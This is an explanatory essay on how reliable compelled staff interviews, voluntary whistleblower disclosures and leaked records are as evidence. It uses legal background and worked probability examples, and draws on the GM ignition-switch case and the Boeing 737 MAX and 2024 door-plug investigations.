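# How reliable compelled staff interviews are compared with voluntary insider disclosures

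## What the three channels are and how to judge them

Compelled staff interviews, voluntary insider disclosures and leaked documents are three of the main ways outsiders find out what goes on inside an organisation that builds something complicated or dangerous. Aircraft regulators, financial supervisors, weapons inspectors, courts and parliamentary committees all rely on them, and anyone overseeing AI developers would have to as well. The people who built a system usually know things that no inspection of the finished product would reveal, such as which test failed or who signed off a late change. But they also depend on the organisation for their pay, may share the blame for what went wrong, and sometimes hold a grudge. So outsiders have to decide how far to believe them and how much to infer from their silence.

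### Interviews, leaks and volunteers

In a compelled interview, the law requires a person to attend or to answer questions, with a penalty for refusing or lying. A regulator, court or legislature may have the power to compel an interview, as may a grand jury in the United States, which is a panel of citizens that hears evidence before a criminal charge. In a leak, someone passes internal documents out of an organisation without its permission. In a voluntary disclosure, an insider gives information to an outside body or the public without having to. Such an insider is often a whistleblower, though that word also covers people who report suspected wrongdoing or danger only to their superiors. A whistleblower who hands a regulator a folder of emails has made both a voluntary disclosure and a leak. Judging the two separately is useful because the emails can be authentic even if the whistleblower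 misinterprets them.

An interviewer has to know enough to ask the right question. A volunteer picks the subject, which helps when outsiders don't know a problem exists, but the volunteer may have seen only part of it. Whoever wrote a leaked memo usually wrote it for colleagues, before any investigation began, and so had less reason to slant it for outsiders. But the leaker still chose which memos to take.

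Many real cases fall in between. "Formal interview" is the wider term for any recorded interview by an official body, whether the law compels the witness or the witness agrees to talk. Employers also arrange interviews. In March 2014, General Motors (GM) hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why it had taken so long to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. He told a Senate subcommittee that his firm had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). A private law firm has no legal power to make anyone talk, but an employee who refuses to talk to the employer's investigator can expect trouble at work.

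Depositions are another mixed form. In a deposition, lawyers question a witness under oath before trial, and the session is usually recorded. This happens during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. A deposition counts as compelled when a subpoena or court rule requires the witness to attend. In one type, the company names a person to speak for it, and that person may know the answers only secondhand.

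A witness who appears voluntarily may still testify under oath. In June 2014 GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, returned to a House subcommittee as she had promised. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the printed record of that hearing, shows that the chairman asked whether she objected to testifying under oath, offered her the chance to have a lawyer advise her, swore her in, and warned her of the penalties in federal law. The oath increased the legal consequences of lying, but her appearance was still voluntary.

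### How a compelled interview runs

Procedures differ between countries and agencies. *ENFG 2 Conduct of typical enforcement investigations* (2025) sets out an unusually clear one, used by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain. FCA investigators normally tell people that they are under investigation when first using legal powers to demand information from them, unless the warning would harm the inquiry. Investigators may hold an early meeting about the scope of the case and the people and documents they want to see. The witness can bring a lawyer. Where appropriate, investigators explain how the authorities can use the answers, and if they record the interview, the witness gets a copy. Someone who fails to attend can be fined or imprisoned, as for contempt of court. Such notice is fair to witnesses and helps investigators by giving people time to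 check their files, but it also gives them time to compare stories.

Whose lawyer attends the interview matters, because an employee may not want to describe a manager's mistake in front of a lawyer who works for the company. The FCA can refuse a particular lawyer who has a conflict of interest or owes a duty of disclosure to someone else, including the witness's employer. The law firm Linklaters has noticed growing resistance to companies' lawyers sitting in on employees' interviews.

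The FCA compels interviews by default, citing fairness, transparency and efficiency. It makes exceptions, for instance for fraud victims and for criminal suspects, whom it may prefer to question voluntarily after warning them of their right to silence. People can decline a voluntary interview, although the FCA may in some cases hold the refusal against them. They cannot insist on being compelled instead, which some people might want because compulsion brings legal protection.

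The protection comes from the privilege against self-incrimination, the right not to give testimony that could help convict oneself. In the United States it rests on the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution. Justice Lewis Powell wrote in the Supreme Court's *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) that a witness can claim the privilege in any proceeding, civil or criminal, and that it covers any answer the witness reasonably believes prosecutors could use or that could lead them to other evidence. This is awkward for anyone investigating a technical failure, because the engineer who knows most about a bad decision is often the one who made it. Powell acknowledged this difficulty, writing that for many offences the only people who can give useful testimony are those who took part.

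A court can order witnesses to testify despite the privilege against self-incrimination if they receive use immunity, a promise that their answers will not be used against them. American law extends the promise to evidence that investigators find by following up the answers. Prosecutors may still bring a case against a witness, but they must prove that their evidence came from a wholly independent source. The witnesses in *Kastigar* refused to answer a grand jury even with this immunity, arguing that they could be compelled only if they were completely protected from prosecution over the matters they discussed. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the order holding them in custody until they answered or the grand jury's term ended. The immunity does not cover lying, so prosecutors can use false testimony to prove perjury.

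Britain reaches a similar result by statute. *Part XI Information Gathering and Investigations* of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 makes a compelled statement generally admissible as evidence, but in most criminal cases the prosecution cannot use it against the person who made it.

Immunity addresses only the witness's fear of a criminal conviction. An employer can still dismiss the witness, customers can sue, and an honest answer may lead to a case against a colleague.

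### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who argue over whether interviews or volunteers are more reliable often mean different things by "reliable". Some mean truth, or how often the statements turn out to be correct. Others mean completeness, which a witness can fail to provide even by answering every question accurately, if nobody asks about the fact that would have changed the investigator's mind.

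Yield, a separate measure, is the number of relevant, previously unknown facts that a channel brings out. A hundred accurate interviews have a yield of zero if they only confirm what the regulator has already read. A volunteer who gets half the details wrong may still add to the yield by being the only person to mention a fault.

The channels should also be judged by when their information arrives relative to the harm. In October 2005 a GM employee was driving a 2006 Chevrolet Impala home from work when she hit a pothole and the engine cut out. In an email quoted at the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing, she called it "a serious safety problem" and predicted a big recall. GM recalled the car in June 2014. Her warning was correct and early, but it stayed inside the company, so outsiders did not benefit from it for nearly nine years.

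Which of these matters most depends on what the information is for. A court about to punish somebody needs truth above all. A regulator trying to prevent the next accident should care more about yield and timing, and can tolerate some false alarms if it can check them. Checking a statement means corroborating it with a source that does not depend on the person who made it. Valukas told the senators that his team had tested what GM's employees said against documents and other witnesses.

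The answer "I don't recall" can score very differently on these measures. It may be true, since engineers sign many forms and forget most of them. It is also one of the safest things a worried witness can say. A single document can disprove a flat denial, but a prosecutor who wants to punish a false claim of forgetting has to prove what the witness remembered. The answer is nearly useless to the investigator, who learns no new fact and cannot rule anything out. A transcript full of such answers might therefore contain no false statements and have no yield.

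### What a denial or a silence is worth

The likelihood ratio puts a number on how far a statement should move an outsider's opinion. It is the probability of hearing the statement if the suspected fault exists, divided by the probability of hearing it if there is no fault. Multiplying the earlier odds of a fault by this ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × P(statement, given a fault) / P(statement, given no fault)

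A ratio of 1 means that the statement is worthless as evidence, however sincere it sounds.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a firm's product has a hidden fault, which is odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. When questioned, staff who know of a fault deny it 60% of the time. Staff at a sound firm deny that there is one 98% of the time; the rest are confused or won't commit themselves. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.98, or about 0.61. It lowers the odds to about 0.26, so the outsider should still think there is about a 21% chance of a fault.

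Now suppose that nobody asks, and the outsider waits for volunteers. Someone comes forward in 10% of faulty firms and in 1% of sound ones. A report has a ratio of 10 and raises the chance of a fault from 30% to about 81%. Silence has a ratio of 0.90/0.99, about 0.91, and leaves the chance near 28%. The same sums are easier to see as counts of firms, taking 1,000 of them, 300 faulty and 700 sound:

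| What the outsider sees | Faulty firms | Sound firms | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff deny a fault when asked | 180 | 686 | 21% |
| Staff give any other answer | 120 | 14 | 90% |
| Someone volunteers a report | 30 | 7 | 81% |
| Nobody volunteers | 270 | 693 | 28% |

On these numbers, interviews reveal problems at 120 faulty firms and volunteers do so at only 30, even though a denial in an interview proves little. That is a real argument for interviewing staff, but only if the outsider knows what to ask about and can conduct interviews at all the firms.

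The value of a denial depends mostly on how often people who know of a fault deny it. If 90% of them would deny it, instead of 60%, a denial leaves the chance of a fault at 28%, no lower than silence does. If only 20% would, the chance falls to 8%. The example also assumes that those questioned know about any fault. If half of those questioned at faulty firms don't know of the fault, and deny it as readily as staff at a sound firm would, the chance after a denial is about 26%.

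The strength of a volunteered report as evidence depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. If someone comes forward at 5% of sound firms instead of 1%, a report raises the chance that the firm is faulty to only 46%. Silence is stronger evidence when people speak up freely about problems. If half of all faulty firms produced a volunteer, silence would lower the chance of a fault to about 18%. Willingness to speak depends a good deal on what happened to the last person who did. At the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Tim Murphy, read out a passage of Valukas's report about a GM employee named Oakley, who had been reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so. Where employees have that fear, their silence is very weak evidence that the cars are safe.

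An outsider also can't simply count denials, because they may not be independent. Two independent denials would lower the chance in the example to about 14%, but it stays at 21% if the second witness is only repeating the first.

### The General Motors ignition switch

A denial of this kind was central to the GM recall. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and some other small cars moved too easily out of the "run" position. When it did, the engine stalled and the airbags would not deploy. Valukas told the Senate that in 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one without changing the part number. GM's investigators thought the switch was the same in all the cars, and spent years wondering why crash data differed so much between older and newer ones.

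John Sprague, an engineer who worked with GM's liability defence team, noticed in 2007 that the airbag trouble stopped after that model year and wondered, correctly, whether somebody had changed the switch. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that the switch's engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, denied making a change when asked in 2009, and again later under oath.

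The oath came in a lawsuit by the parents of Brooke Melton, who died after her 2005 Cobalt crashed in Georgia in March 2010. Beasley Allen's *Complaint* (2014), which that law firm and others filed when the parents sued GM again, describes what happened. In December 2012, an engineer working for the family and one from GM tested the switch from Melton's car beside a replacement part. Her switch took far less force to turn than GM's minimum, and the replacement took significantly more than hers. In February 2013, a court ordered GM to produce its documents on the switch's design and testing. GM produced what it said were all of them, and none concerned a change to the part.

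The family's lawyers deposed DeGiorgio on 29 April 2013. It is unclear from the complaint whether he was subpoenaed. He testified that he knew of no official mechanical change to the switch between 2005 and 2010. He said he had taken apart a couple of recent switches and seen nothing out of the norm. When the lawyers showed him photographs of an old switch and a newer one, he agreed that he could see a difference but said he had never noticed it before. He also said, "We certainly did not approve a detent plunger design change," referring to the small spring-loaded part that holds the key in place. Images by McSwain Engineering (2014) in the House record, including a CT scan of a 2005 switch, show where the plunger sits.

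In May DeGiorgio signed the correction sheet for his deposition without changing those answers. In June GM told the family in writing that it had not approved any such change. GM based this denial on DeGiorgio's testimony, so it added no independent evidence. The family settled in August.

GM disclosed the approval on 24 February 2014, in a letter to the US road safety regulator about the recall. The signed form reached Congress soon afterwards. It is dated 26 April 2006 and, according to Beasley Allen, has DeGiorgio's signature.

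The physical comparison came first, the denial second and the document that settled the matter last. Valukas concluded that GM's staff did not understand that the switch had changed until the family's expert took the parts apart and compared them, and that GM then took another ten months to recall the car. The earlier denials should have carried less weight. Suppose the crash data had made an investigator in 2009 80% sure that somebody had changed the switch. At the invented rates used above, a denial would have lowered that only to 71%, while opening two switches would have settled whether the part had changed.

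Whether DeGiorgio lied is a separate question. The Meltons' lawyers alleged that his testimony was perjury. According to International Business Times, he said during nearly ten hours of questioning on 19 May 2014 that he had forgotten the approval, a seven-year-old decision that was one of several changes made at the time. Fortune (2014), drawing on Valukas's report, wrote that he made the replacement secretly and knew he was breaking engineering standards, but saw no evidence that he had been planning an alibi. Valukas left the credibility of witnesses for government officials, and perhaps judges and juries, to decide.

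## The Boeing 737 MAX: company records, interviews and whistleblowers

The congressional staff who investigated the Boeing 737 MAX had already received hundreds of thousands of pages of records when they questioned the two executives who had run the programme. In the GM case, by contrast, a family's lawyers heard an engineer's denial long before they saw the form that disproved it. The order in the Boeing case makes it fairly easy to separate what the records revealed from what the questioning added.

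### MCAS and the two crashes

The 737 MAX was an update of an airliner first certified in 1967. Its larger engines, mounted in a different position, made it less stable in some conditions, and Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to compensate. MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, appeared too high. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not check it against the other. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down until the pilots worked out how to cut it off.

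Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a false reading from one sensor set off MCAS, more than 20 times on the first flight and four times on the second. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash.

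The Lion Air aircraft had behaved the same way on its previous flight, the day before. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cut-off switches to disconnect electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain's entry in the maintenance log accurately listed the warnings but did not mention the switches, and the next crew took off without knowing that using them had worked.

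### What Boeing's records revealed

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, is the most detailed account of how the aircraft came to be built this way. Over 18 months the committee held five hearings, sent 23 oversight letters and collected roughly 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and other sources. Its staff conducted about two dozen official interviews, and numerous whistleblowers also sent it information. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and its language is often accusatory. But it quotes and dates the records behind most of its findings, so readers can often use the evidence even if they disagree with the conclusions.

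Twelve of the 23 letters were requests for records. In response, Boeing itself gave papers to a body with the power to subpoena them, so these were not leaks or voluntary disclosures by staff. The process is closer to discovery in a lawsuit, and its weakness is that the company searches its own files, a problem the Melton family ran into with GM.

In November 2012, more than four years before the FAA certified the aircraft, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues about flight simulator tests in which the stabiliser had moved when it should not have. One test pilot, helped by good teamwork, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", which the FAA uses to mean a failure expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The engineer asked whether trained pilots would react fast enough for Boeing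 to treat the failure as merely "hazardous", or whether Boeing should assume that some would not.

Boeing chose the milder category, but the finding reappeared in six internal papers on MCAS's requirements, called coordination sheets, between July 2015 and June 2018. The sheets used nearly the same wording each time. They described the failure as hazardous if the pilot reacted in the typical time of about four seconds, but catastrophic if the reaction took more than ten seconds, because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. The last sheet came out more than a year after airlines had started flying the MAX.

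These papers don't prove that Boeing's engineers thought MCAS was likely to cause a crash. The engineers had seen one very slow pilot reaction and one quick one, and FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. But the committee quoted a review by an international panel of aviation authorities, which found no studies to support the FAA's figures for how fast pilots recognise a fault and react to it. The simulator tests also left out the other alarms that a broken sensor would set off at the same time.

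The hazard category affected how many sensors were required. The committee quoted FAA guidance that no single failure should be able to produce a catastrophic result. Boeing's own hazard assessment did not rate an unwanted MCAS activation as dangerous enough to require backup features such as a second sensor. A colleague who knew about either the ten-second result or the number of sensors therefore had a reason to ask about the other.

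On 17 December 2015, a Boeing engineer sent an internal email asking whether MCAS left the aircraft "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" (AOA means angle of attack) or whether the system did some checking. The engineer was an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who checks designs on the FAA's behalf. These representatives did much of the certification work because the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing by November 2016. The aircraft went into service with MCAS still dependent on one sensor. The public saw the email at a committee hearing on 30 October 2019, a year after the Lion Air crash.

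In the meantime MCAS had become more powerful. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned it to work at lower speeds and to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, rather than 0.6. That June a test pilot noticed MCAS working against him as he tried to trim the aircraft, and the authorised representative who had asked about the sensors raised concerns again. On 15 June an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague replied, "if they are faulty then MCAS shuts down immediately." MCAS did not shut down immediately on either of the flights that crashed. A week later, those at a meeting decided that no redesign was needed to deal with faulty readings, reasoning that other systems would also react to the failure and that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison.

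The June exchange shows that internal documents can be wrong even when there is no outsider to mislead. The colleague presumably believed the answer, but it was incorrect. An email like this is good evidence of what engineers were worried about and what they told each other. Investigators had flight data for how the aircraft behaved.

Documents can also leave motive open to dispute. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, which an employee emailed round on 7 June, emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. The group agreed to keep using the name internally but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. An authorised representative agreed. The committee read this as a plan to avoid scrutiny. Boeing replied in September 2020 that its staff had told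 the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS many times, by name, and had explicitly called it new. It also pointed out that the group's manager had agreed to keep the name.

The committee conceded that Boeing had told the FAA about MCAS and sometimes described it as new. But it objected that Boeing's letter left out the half of the plan that dealt with outsiders. The minutes are fairly strong evidence of motive, because the employees wrote the reason down themselves. They are weaker evidence of a policy set by senior officials, because none attended the meeting.

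There was less to dispute about the ten-second finding. Boeing told the committee that it could find no record of giving the FAA any of the six coordination sheets, and that no rule required it to do so. At least four authorised representatives had written, reviewed, approved or received the sheets, and the committee found no sign that any of the four had told the FAA.

### What the interviews added

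Staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee questioned Michael Teal, the former chief project engineer of the 737 MAX, on 11 May 2020 and Keith Leverkuhn, who had been in overall charge of the programme, on 19 May. In preliminary findings published that March, the committee (2020) had already counted about 600,000 pages of records and 20 official interviews. The staff therefore knew about the sensor, the simulator test and the redesign before they interviewed either man. Research on interviewing, discussed later, gives some reasons to gather evidence before questioning people.

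It is unclear whether the law compelled the two men to attend. A lawyer for the majority staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee opened Teal's interview by describing it as "requested" by the chairman, Peter DeFazio, and introduced Leverkuhn's the same way. That wording suggests the men agreed to attend, but a witness may agree to a request because a subpoena would follow a refusal. Boeing's in-house counsel and lawyers from Kirkland & Ellis attended both formal interviews on the company's behalf, so Boeing heard everything the two men said.

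Teal had approved the redesign of MCAS in March 2016. He confirmed to the staff that at the time he did not know:

- that MCAS relied on a single sensor;
- that it could activate repeatedly;
- that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted activation, with a result the pilot called catastrophic.

The staff put all three points to Teal in one question, and he replied, "That is correct." He said he had learned of the ten-second result only while preparing for the interview. So without the records, the staff would not have known to ask about that result, and Teal would not have known the answer.

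The hazard was already known by this point, but the interviews gave new information about who had known of it. Teal said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. He told the staff that "technical leaders well below my level" would have dealt with such details, according to Bloomberg's *Senior Boeing Engineers Unaware of 737 Max Issues Before Crashes*. Leverkuhn had not known about the ten-second result either, though he understood in general that a slow reaction to some faults could be catastrophic. It took an interview to establish that the person approving the design had, by his own account, never heard the junior engineer's question, whereas an email could have shown only that the engineer asked it and that it was a good one.

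Teal's claim of ignorance was embarrassing for a chief engineer, which makes it more believable. It was also convenient, because someone who did not know about a danger cannot have concealed it. The committee accepted his account. Lists of who received the six coordination sheets would offer some independent corroboration, although people may not have read the sheets they received.

The interviews were much less informative about the pilots' manual. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after the redesign was approved, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed an FAA official to ask whether Boeing could remove references to MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and training material. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated only far outside normal flying conditions. The FAA official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed.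 As a result, most pilots who flew the MAX before the Lion Air crash had never heard of MCAS.

The staff asked Teal whether he had known Forkner was planning this request, when he first learned of it, whether anyone had told him in advance that Boeing might make it, and whether he had known about it before the meeting that approved the redesign. Teal answered "I don't recall" to all four. Leverkuhn said he had not been aware of the request at the time. Both men thought somebody should have told Forkner about the redesign, but neither was certain anybody had.

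Teal's four answers, honest or not, gave the staff no new information. Leverkuhn's answer was more useful because it was a denial that a document could disprove. Emails and meeting records are the only source for the timing of the two events on 30 March. After both interviews, the committee said it still did not know whether anyone had coordinated them.

An investigator who had only the interviews would have got a misleading picture of the engineering. According to HeraldNet, both men denied that the aircraft had any design flaw beyond an assumption about how pilots would react. Shepardson and Rucinski reported for Reuters that Leverkuhn defended the decision to tie MCAS to a single sensor and said he did not consider the development of the aircraft a failure. Boeing was by then changing MCAS to use both sensors. Leverkuhn may have been sincere, but he was defending his own programme.

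Investigators can use records to test a witness's memory, but they can easily overstate the result, as a third interview shows. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, spoke to the staff in December 2019. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's lawyer said DeFazio had requested this interview too. Bahrami said he did not recall any conversations with Boeing officials about the MAX between the two crashes. Boeing's records contained an email of 24 January 2019 in which a senior Boeing official asked him for a few minutes to talk about Lion Air, and his reply planning to speak to her the next day.

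The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee concluded that Bahrami's recollection was "not accurate", but acknowledged that it did not know whether the call had taken place. The emails show that the two arranged a conversation, so they probably had one, but settling the question would require a phone record or the other person's account. Bahrami's other answers were more revealing. He was not familiar with the details of the FAA's own December 2018 risk assessment, which estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. He also did not know about the ten-second test, although the committee had made it public at a widely reported hearing five weeks earlier.

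### Mark Forkner, the missing witness

The largest gap in the House inquiry was that the committee could not interview Forkner. It could not determine whether he knew about the redesign when he sent his email to the FAA, and the email itself does not show this. Either he knowingly left out something the FAA official needed to hear, or his colleagues had let him give the regulator an outdated description without knowing it was outdated.

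Some of his messages to colleagues came out anyway. In instant messages from November 2016, Forkner told another Boeing pilot that MCAS was behaving wildly in the simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Boeing gave these messages to the Justice Department early in 2019, but Congress and the public did not see them until that October. They suggest that he learned of the expanded MCAS only after his March email, though people are not always careful or literal when they chat with a colleague.

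In January 2020 the committee received a second batch of Boeing's internal messages, including some from the chief technical pilot about training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots moving from the older 737 to train in a simulator. In March 2017 the pilot wrote to colleagues that Boeing would not allow such a requirement and would confront any regulator who tried to impose one. That December he boasted of the money he had saved the company by talking airlines out of simulator training. These messages are good evidence of his aims, but they don't resolve the question about March 2016.

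Federal prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud in 2021, alleging that he had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. The acquittal is a good reason not to treat a striking message as a confession, although it establishes only that prosecutors failed to prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, not what he knew on the morning of 30 March 2016.

Besides Forkner, the committee failed to secure interviews with several former senior FAA officials. Government records were also slow to arrive. Seventeen months after its first request, the committee still could not tell how much of the FAA's material it had received.

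### The Senate inquiry and its 57 whistleblowers

Over the same period, the Senate Commerce Committee relied much more heavily on volunteers. It began its inquiry in April 2019, when whistleblowers started contacting its staff, and reported in December 2020. The inquiry covered the FAA's oversight of aviation safety as a whole, and the committee said that the MAX was not its focus. By the end, 57 whistleblowers from government, industry and universities had come forward.

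The FAA was less forthcoming. The chairman, Roger Wicker, sent it seven letters with more than 30 specific requests, and it left more than half of the requests unanswered. The staff reviewed about 13,000 pages of documents, according to the report, but Wicker put the number above 15,000 in the Senate Commerce Committee's accompanying announcement, *Wicker Releases Committee's FAA Investigation Report*. He also asked to interview 21 FAA employees. The staff interviewed nine, and three others left the agency before they were made available.

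The committee found inconsistencies and contradictions in the documents and interviews, and in one case a "possible lack of candor", but it judged that the evidence as a whole firmly supported the vast majority of the whistleblowers' allegations. This result is encouraging for voluntary disclosures, but it does not provide an accuracy rate, because the committee did not say how many allegations it had tested or how many failed. The committee was also assessing people whose information had prompted its inquiry. The FAA said that it was reviewing the report, that the report contained a number of unsubstantiated allegations, and that it stood by its own safety review of the MAX.

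Some of the allegations are considerably more convincing because sources outside the committee corroborated them. Whistleblowers had warned FAA managers for several years about 88 used aircraft that Southwest Airlines had bought abroad and put into service on the basis of deficient paperwork. In October 2019, after a briefing on a forthcoming report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the head of the FAA's own audit office urged the agency to ground the aircraft that nobody had yet inspected. The FAA refused and gave the airline several more months. Separately, the US Special Counsel, whose office handles disclosures by federal employees, told the president that the FAA appeared to have misled Congress about its staff's training and competence.

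Wicker's inquiry is also less open to the charge of partisanship than the House report, because he is a Republican and was criticising an agency in a Republican administration. The two inquiries were led by different parties and used different mixtures of evidence, yet both concluded that FAA managers had sided with companies against their own technical staff.

One of the Senate's whistleblowers tested pilots' reactions by putting three flight crews in a simulator of the previous 737 model, which did not have MCAS, and giving them a runaway stabiliser, the fault that Boeing assumed an MCAS failure would resemble. All three crews recovered, taking 7, 9 and 11 seconds to identify the problem and 49, 53 and 62 seconds to finish correcting it. The whistleblower concluded that real reactions took up to four times as long as the four seconds Boeing had assumed, but the identification times don't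 support this, since even the longest was less than three times Boeing's figure. Three crews in an informal test can't establish how pilots in general behave. But the result is consistent with Boeing's own 2012 test, and the slowest crew was about as slow as the pilot who had found the failure catastrophic.

### Whether insiders had warned about MCAS

This evidence doesn't show whether an insider could have voluntarily alerted outsiders before the first crash. The two best-known Boeing whistleblowers, Ed Pierson and Curtis Ewbank, gave warnings about different subjects and at different times.

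Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. On 9 June 2018, more than four months before the Lion Air crash, he emailed the general manager of the 737 programme, Scott Campbell, about exhausting schedule pressure and its effect on quality. "Frankly right now all my internal warning bells are going off," he wrote, adding that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft. When they met five weeks later, Pierson told Campbell that the military would halt production over problems like these. By Pierson's account, Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing continued to increase production.

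Hindsight could not have distorted Pierson's email, because he wrote it before the first crash. Campbell's alleged remark, however, rests on what Pierson told the House committee in December 2019, after both crashes. More importantly, in the email Pierson warned about how workers were building the aircraft and did not mention MCAS or its sensor. Even if Boeing had stopped the line and fixed every defect he could find, MCAS would still have depended on one sensor. He also sent his warning up the management chain, where no regulator would see it. Workmanship at Renton became a public issue again in 2024, when a panel blew out of another MAX in flight.

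Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, made a complaint more closely related to the cause of the crashes. He filed it internally after the second crash, saying that managers had rejected safety improvements to the MAX because of their cost, and newspapers reported it in October 2019. One of these improvements was synthetic airspeed, a computed estimate that the aircraft can compare with its measured speed. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found emails from February 2013 about an engineer's request for such a system, which Boeing already used on its 787. Managers turned it down because it was expensive and might have led to simulator training for pilots.

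Those emails corroborate an important part of the complaint. A system that compared speeds might have helped to expose bad sensor data, but asking for one in 2013 was not a warning that MCAS could push an aircraft into a dive. Ewbank's direct criticism of MCAS appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021). Democratic staff wrote it after interviewing seven named whistleblowers several times over months. Ewbank told them that MCAS had escaped proper scrutiny because Boeing took a "slice and dice" approach to certifying the aircraft. He also said that flaws in the aircraft's old crew-alerting system had been "creatively hidden or outright withheld" from the FAA. By then two aircraft had crashed and several official bodies had criticised how Boeing presented MCAS, so his account helped to explain a known failure.

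Before the crashes, the engineers in the 2015 and 2016 emails gave the warnings that came closest to the fault, but only to colleagues. The authorised representatives are the most troubling case, because they were supposed to pass safety information to the FAA and at least four of them had seen the ten-second finding. An FAA official who took their silence as a sign that MCAS was safe would have been badly mistaken.

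An internal Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave to the House committee helps to explain that silence. It covered authorised representatives in 2016, when certification of the MAX was at its busiest. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In December 2020, Congress extended federal whistleblower protection to the employees, contractors and suppliers of aircraft manufacturers. An engineer who had taken the single-sensor question outside Boeing in 2015 would have lacked this protection, which airline employees already had.

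## The Boeing door plug of 2024: what workers told accident investigators

The committees that investigated MCAS could check testimony against many company records. When a panel came off another 737 MAX in flight on 5 January 2024, the most important record did not exist, so investigators had to ask factory workers what had happened.

A door plug is a panel that fills an opening some airlines use for an extra emergency exit. One came away from Alaska Airlines flight 1282 at about 14,830 feet, soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon, leaving a hole roughly 29 inches wide and 59 inches high. The pilots landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries.

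Four bolts should have stopped the plug from sliding upward. The bolt holes lacked the damage that bolts would have caused if the plug had torn loose from them, so the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the bolts were missing before the plug came off. Faint outlines left by washers showed that bolts had once been fitted, and the plug had arrived at Boeing's Renton factory with all four in place. In September 2023 Boeing workers opened it so that staff from Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage, could replace five faulty rivets beside it, and somebody later closed it without the bolts.

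The most urgent question was whether other aircraft had the same fault, and answering it took inspections rather than interviews. The FAA ordered inspections of 171 aircraft. By the end of January, airlines had checked all but four, and every aircraft they checked had its door plug bolts.

### An investigator that does not assign blame

Federal law allows the NTSB to subpoena witnesses and records, but it is unclear whether the agency compelled any of the factory workers to talk, so their sessions are best described as formal interviews. The NTSB looks for causes and recommends changes, but doesn't assign fault. Its regulations describe its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties", and federal law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. Other agencies handle punishment. Air Data News reported that Boeing paid the FAA a $3.139 million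 penalty in January 2026 for hundreds of quality violations, some connected to the door plug.

This separation gives only limited reassurance to a worker deciding whether to talk, because it does not amount to use immunity. On 6 March 2024, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, was asked whether a Justice Department investigation might affect her own. She said that she and the NTSB's lawyers were concerned that employees would not feel safe speaking to them, according to the transcript in U.S. Senator Maria Cantwell's *Commerce Committee Hearing on the National Transportation Safety Board Investigations Report* (2024).

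### Who opened the plug

The NTSB never found out who opened the plug or who closed it. All 24 members of the factory's door team, their manager and various other staff gave statements. Investigators then interviewed 17 Boeing employees and three people working for Spirit. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), no one who gave a statement or interview said they knew who had done either job or why there was no paperwork.

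The missing paperwork was a removal record, which Boeing requires whenever workers disturb an installation that inspectors have already accepted. The record lists the steps for putting everything back and calls for a new inspection. The person doing the work usually creates it. Boeing searched its systems and found no removal record for this plug. Security video might have shown who did the work, but Boeing kept recordings for only 30 days, and the accident happened more than three months after the work.

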